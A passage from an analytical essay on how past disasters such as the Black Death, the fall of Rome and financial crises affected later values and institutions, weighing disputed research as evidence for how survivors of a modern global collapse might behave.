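Serfdom there also tightened about 150 years after the first outbreak, so there may have been other causes, such as western Europe's growing demand for eastern grain.

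Comparisons within Germany suggest that the death toll itself mattered. Areas that lost more people were more likely to see forced labor decline, and Jedwab and colleagues report that the effects on politics lasted into the nineteenth century. In the 1871 election, the antidemocratic Conservative Party's vote share was 11 to 14 percentage points lower in districts with one standard deviation more exposure to the plague. But both the plague's severity and the strength of the lords varied from west to east, so it is hard to be sure which explains the votes.

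Egypt had a third kind of outcome. Much of western Europe relied on rain, so survivors there could give up the worst land and farm the best. Egyptian farming relied on irrigation works that took roughly the same labor to maintain however many people were left. The works fell into disrepair, floods damaged the fields, and some farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs even harder. Wages in Cairo fell. Modern power grids, water systems and chip factories also need a large skilled workforce, so in this respect a modern society resembles medieval Egypt more than medieval England.

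### The massacres of Jews

The plague that helped free England's serfs also set off the worst persecution of Jews in medieval Europe. Christians accused Jews of poisoning wells. At least 363 European cities had Jewish communities just before the plague, and about half of these communities were destroyed or driven out. In Basel, townspeople forced the council to swear that it would burn the city's Jews, and about 600 people died in a wooden house built for the purpose.

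*Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, by Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, compares plague death rates and the persecution of Jews across 124 cities. The plague caused the wave of massacres, but persecution was less likely in the cities that lost the most people. The economists argue that badly hit cities had more need of their Jewish merchants, doctors and lenders. The protective effect was 50% larger where Jews lent money, and it vanished where other lenders were available nearby. It was also weaker close to places where people had earlier accused Jews of ritual murder. So some Jewish communities survived because their neighbors found them useful, and a minority that wasn't seen as useful would lack that protection.

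Self-government didn't protect Jews either. Finley and Koyama, whose work Jedwab and colleagues summarize, studied 340 Jewish communities in the Holy Roman Empire. Violence was 20% to 25% more intense in places governed by bishops, archbishops or self-governing imperial cities. Jews were safer under the emperor or one of the major secular princes, who had more power and more reason to protect them. So even if some survivors of a collapse formed small democratic communities, those communities might treat their own members well and still murder the people they blamed for the disaster.

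In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) study how long such attitudes last, using 325 German towns that had Jewish communities both in the Middle Ages and between the world wars. In 235 of them, people attacked Jews during the plague. Voigtländer and Voth treat these attacks as a sign of existing hatred that the plague brought into the open. They compare how these towns and the other 90 behaved almost 600 years later.

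| Measure | Towns with no plague-era attack | Towns with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent attack on Jews in the 1920s | 1.1% of towns | 8.2% of towns |
| Nazi vote, May 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Deportations per 100 Jewish residents | 24.2 | 35.6 |
| Letters to the Nazi paper *Der Stürmer* per 10,000 people | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Synagogue damaged or destroyed in 1938 | 79.1% of towns | 93.8% of towns |

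The persistence is surprising because Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550, so people in many towns must have passed on a hatred of Jews when no Jews lived there. The link was weaker in trading cities and in cities that grew quickly after 1750, which suggests that contact with outsiders and new arrivals weakens such attitudes.

If the result is right, harmful values can survive much longer than the last section's example assumed. If a difference between two towns shrank by a tenth each generation, less than 10% of it would remain after 580 years.

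But the result is disputed. The most striking comparison, in the first row, rests on only 20 attacks, 19 in towns with a plague-era attack and one in a town without. One more attack in the second group would have halved the ratio.

Guinnane and Hoffman (2025), in *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, reanalyzed the data and found most of the results fragile. In the original regression, a plague-era attack on Jews was associated with a Nazi vote 1.4 percentage points higher in 1928. With a method based on medians, which is less sensitive to a few extreme towns, the difference fell to 0.3 points and was no longer statistically significant. Fourteen of the 16 most extreme towns were in Bavaria, where the Nazi Party began. Guinnane and Hoffman think lasting regional differences in politics and religion explain the pattern better than an inherited hatred of Jews.

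Joseph Francis also challenged the study, after using large language models to recode its historical sources. In *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis*, Voigtländer and Voth (2026) reply that his data overturn none of their conclusions and that most of the individual results remain statistically significant. They add that his coding contains many linguistic and historical mistakes.

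A more general problem with this kind of research is that neighboring towns tend to resemble each other, so 325 towns provide much less than 325 independent pieces of evidence. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks for this to 25 well-known studies of how the distant past affects the present, including the one on plague-era attacks. The effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the results stopped being statistically significant. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) have since proposed stricter tests, one of which replaces the historical cause with random geographical noise to see whether the noise predicts the outcome equally well.

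It therefore seems plausible that some local hatreds outlived the plague by centuries, but the six-hundred-year figure is too unreliable to use in an estimate of v. Even if the figure is right, it is evidence that values survive a disaster, not that the disaster made them worse.

### When states collapsed

Europe's kingdoms survived the plague. The usual examples of government itself collapsing are the end of the Bronze Age in the eastern Mediterranean and the end of Roman rule in western Europe.

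Around 1200 BC the palaces that had ruled much of Greece burned or fell into ruin. Their clerks had used a script called Linear B, mainly to keep accounts, and when the palaces went nobody had a use for it. Greeks did not write again for some four hundred years. In about the eighth century BC they adapted an alphabet from the neighboring Phoenicians, who had never lost the skill of writing.

In Greece, independent city-states replaced the fallen palace kingdoms. Athens, one of these city-states, became a democracy about seven centuries after the collapse. We can't assume the collapse caused this, since many other fallen kingdoms gave way to new kings, but the Greek case shows that losing literacy for centuries need not ruin a society's later institutions.

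Rome's fall also did great damage. The city had perhaps a million inhabitants at its height and only tens of thousands a few centuries later. No European city reached a million again until London did in about 1800. Literacy survived, mostly in the Church, but long-distance trade and large-scale building declined across much of the west.

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that the modern world could not have emerged without the fall of Rome. No later empire managed to rule most of Europe, so its states had to compete with one another, and thinkers or merchants who were persecuted in one state could move to another. In his view, this competition made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible. He contrasts Europe mainly with China, where new dynasties repeatedly reunited the country after a collapse.

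If Scheidel is right, a collapse can improve the long-run future, though in this case the benefit took more than a thousand years to arrive. His argument is hard to test because there has been only one industrial revolution. It also doesn't fully apply to a rebuilt civilization, because competition between states could help while they were industrializing but be dangerous once they were racing to build AI.

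In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who studies collapse and existential risk, surveys the fall of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. He calls states built on domination "Goliaths" and argues that many of their subjects benefited when these states collapsed, because they no longer had to pay taxes to a distant elite or fight in its wars. Skeletons suggest that people in former Roman lands grew taller after the empire fell.

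This usefully corrects histories that rely on what elites wrote. But taller skeletons may partly reflect a smaller population with more land per person, as with the higher wages after the plague, and people who died young and left no trace are missing from the evidence. Kemp himself expects a modern collapse to be much worse. Most people in a Roman province could farm, but most people today depend on global supply chains, and some states now have nuclear weapons.

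### Attitudes after smaller disasters

Surveys and experiments can measure attitudes more directly than skeletons or tax records can, though only after much smaller disasters.

*Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Michele Gelfand and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of 6,823 people in 33 countries about how strict their society's norms were and how severely people reacted when someone broke them. Countries with a history of natural disasters, territorial threats or dense population tended to be stricter. The correlation with natural disasters was a little under 0.5. A comparison of countries can't show that the threats came first, but a later study of 86 nonindustrial societies found a similar link. Strict norms can help people coordinate in an emergency, but they may also leave less room for dissenters, which would make it harder for a society to correct its moral mistakes.

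War seems to make people more cooperative, at least with their neighbors. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman, Chytilová and colleagues, 2016) reviewed nearly 20 studies with data from more than 40 countries. People exposed to more violence were generally more likely to join local groups and to share with others in experiments. There is less evidence about how they treat outsiders, and some of it is discouraging. In experiments in Georgia and Sierra Leone, people who had lived through war as children or young adults shared more equally with members of their own group but not with others. This fits fairly well with Tomasik's worry about loyal groups that are cruel to everyone else.

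Earthquakes make people more religious. Jeanet Bentzen (2019), in *Acts of God?*, combined earthquake records with surveys from districts around the world and found that religiosity rose after an earthquake nearby. The increase faded with time, but the children of immigrants from earthquake-prone places were still more religious than others. Whether greater religiosity makes a society better or worse depends a lot on the religion, since churches ran both medieval hospitals and some of the territories where Jews suffered most.

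Economic disasters have a clearer political effect. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) covers more than 800 elections in 20 developed countries between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, so a party with 10% would rise to 13%. Ordinary recessions had no comparable effect. Most of the change was gone within ten years, but if advanced AI arrived during those years, it could make the change permanent, which is the danger Denkenberger described.

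### What people learned

Disasters could also leave behind better institutions. MacAskill and one of his critics disagree about whether the 1918 influenza improved the response to COVID-19, and there is some evidence for each view. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918–1919 Influenza Pandemic* (Markel et al., 2007) compared 43 cities and found fewer deaths where officials had closed schools and banned gatherings earlier and for longer. Such research shaped American pandemic plans, and governments used the same measures in 2020. But researchers worked out this lesson almost ninety years after the pandemic, using old newspapers and death records that might not survive a collapse.

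In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea. The government then changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and in early 2020 South Korea was testing for COVID-19 far more widely than most countries. The MERS outbreak thus prepared South Korea better than the 1918 flu pandemic, which killed tens of millions, had prepared most other countries.

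After the First World War, governments founded the League of Nations to prevent another one, and it failed within twenty years. After the Second, they founded the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, all of which still exist. The effects of defeat on Germany varied even more. Defeat in 1918 led to a weak democracy, a rise in antisemitism and then the Nazis. Defeat in 1945 led to a stable democracy in the west of the country and a communist dictatorship in the east. Much of the difference was due to the occupying powers.

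### How far the past can be a guide

None of these disasters killed most of humanity. In GiveWell's post, Beckstead lists the worst by the share of the world's population they killed. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, the 1918 influenza 3% to 5%, the First World War 1% to 4% and the Second World War 2% to 4%. A collapse that killed 90% or 99% of people would be well outside this range.

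England's government and universities survived the Black Death. The country still had a king, a parliament and courts, so landlords could pass laws against higher wages. Oxford had about 1,190 students in the two decades before 1340 and about 1,550 at the end of the century, although England had far fewer people by then. A society that lost 99 people in every 100 might have no one to pass laws or teach, so the evidence from 1350 can't show how its survivors would behave.

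In the comments under the post, Colin Rust pointed out that the Black Death is usually thought to have helped social progress in western Europe. Beckstead replied that this shows little, because the rapid progress of recent centuries hadn't begun by 1350, so the plague couldn't have interrupted it. A modern society may depend on conditions that medieval society didn't have and so couldn't lose. Rust agreed that the world had changed a great deal since then and said he had only wanted to correct the example.

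Beckstead's reply is sound, but it applies to both encouraging and discouraging examples. If the end of English serfdom is weak evidence that a modern collapse would free people, the massacres of Jews are also weak evidence that it would make people crueler.

Rust also warned against studying disasters one at a time, because they tend to cluster. The First World War arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza and the Second World War. It also killed many scientists, including the physicist Henry Moseley, and Rust recalled that by some measures world trade didn't return to its prewar level until the 1990s. Studying an earthquake or a banking crisis in isolation misses such chains, which could be the main way a modern collapse did its damage.

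Finally, almost every society in these examples had neighbors. Cities emptied by the plague recovered by 1500 on average, mainly because people moved in from elsewhere, and some cities offered newcomers immediate citizenship or years without taxes. The Greeks got their alphabet from Phoenicia, and West Germany got American aid. Outsiders could also do harm, as when stronger states conquered weakened ones. After a global collapse, there might be no intact society to help or conquer the survivors, unless a few countries such as Australia and New Zealand came through with their governments and industry working. The values of the rebuilt world could then depend more on how those countries treated everyone else than on how disasters generally affect people.
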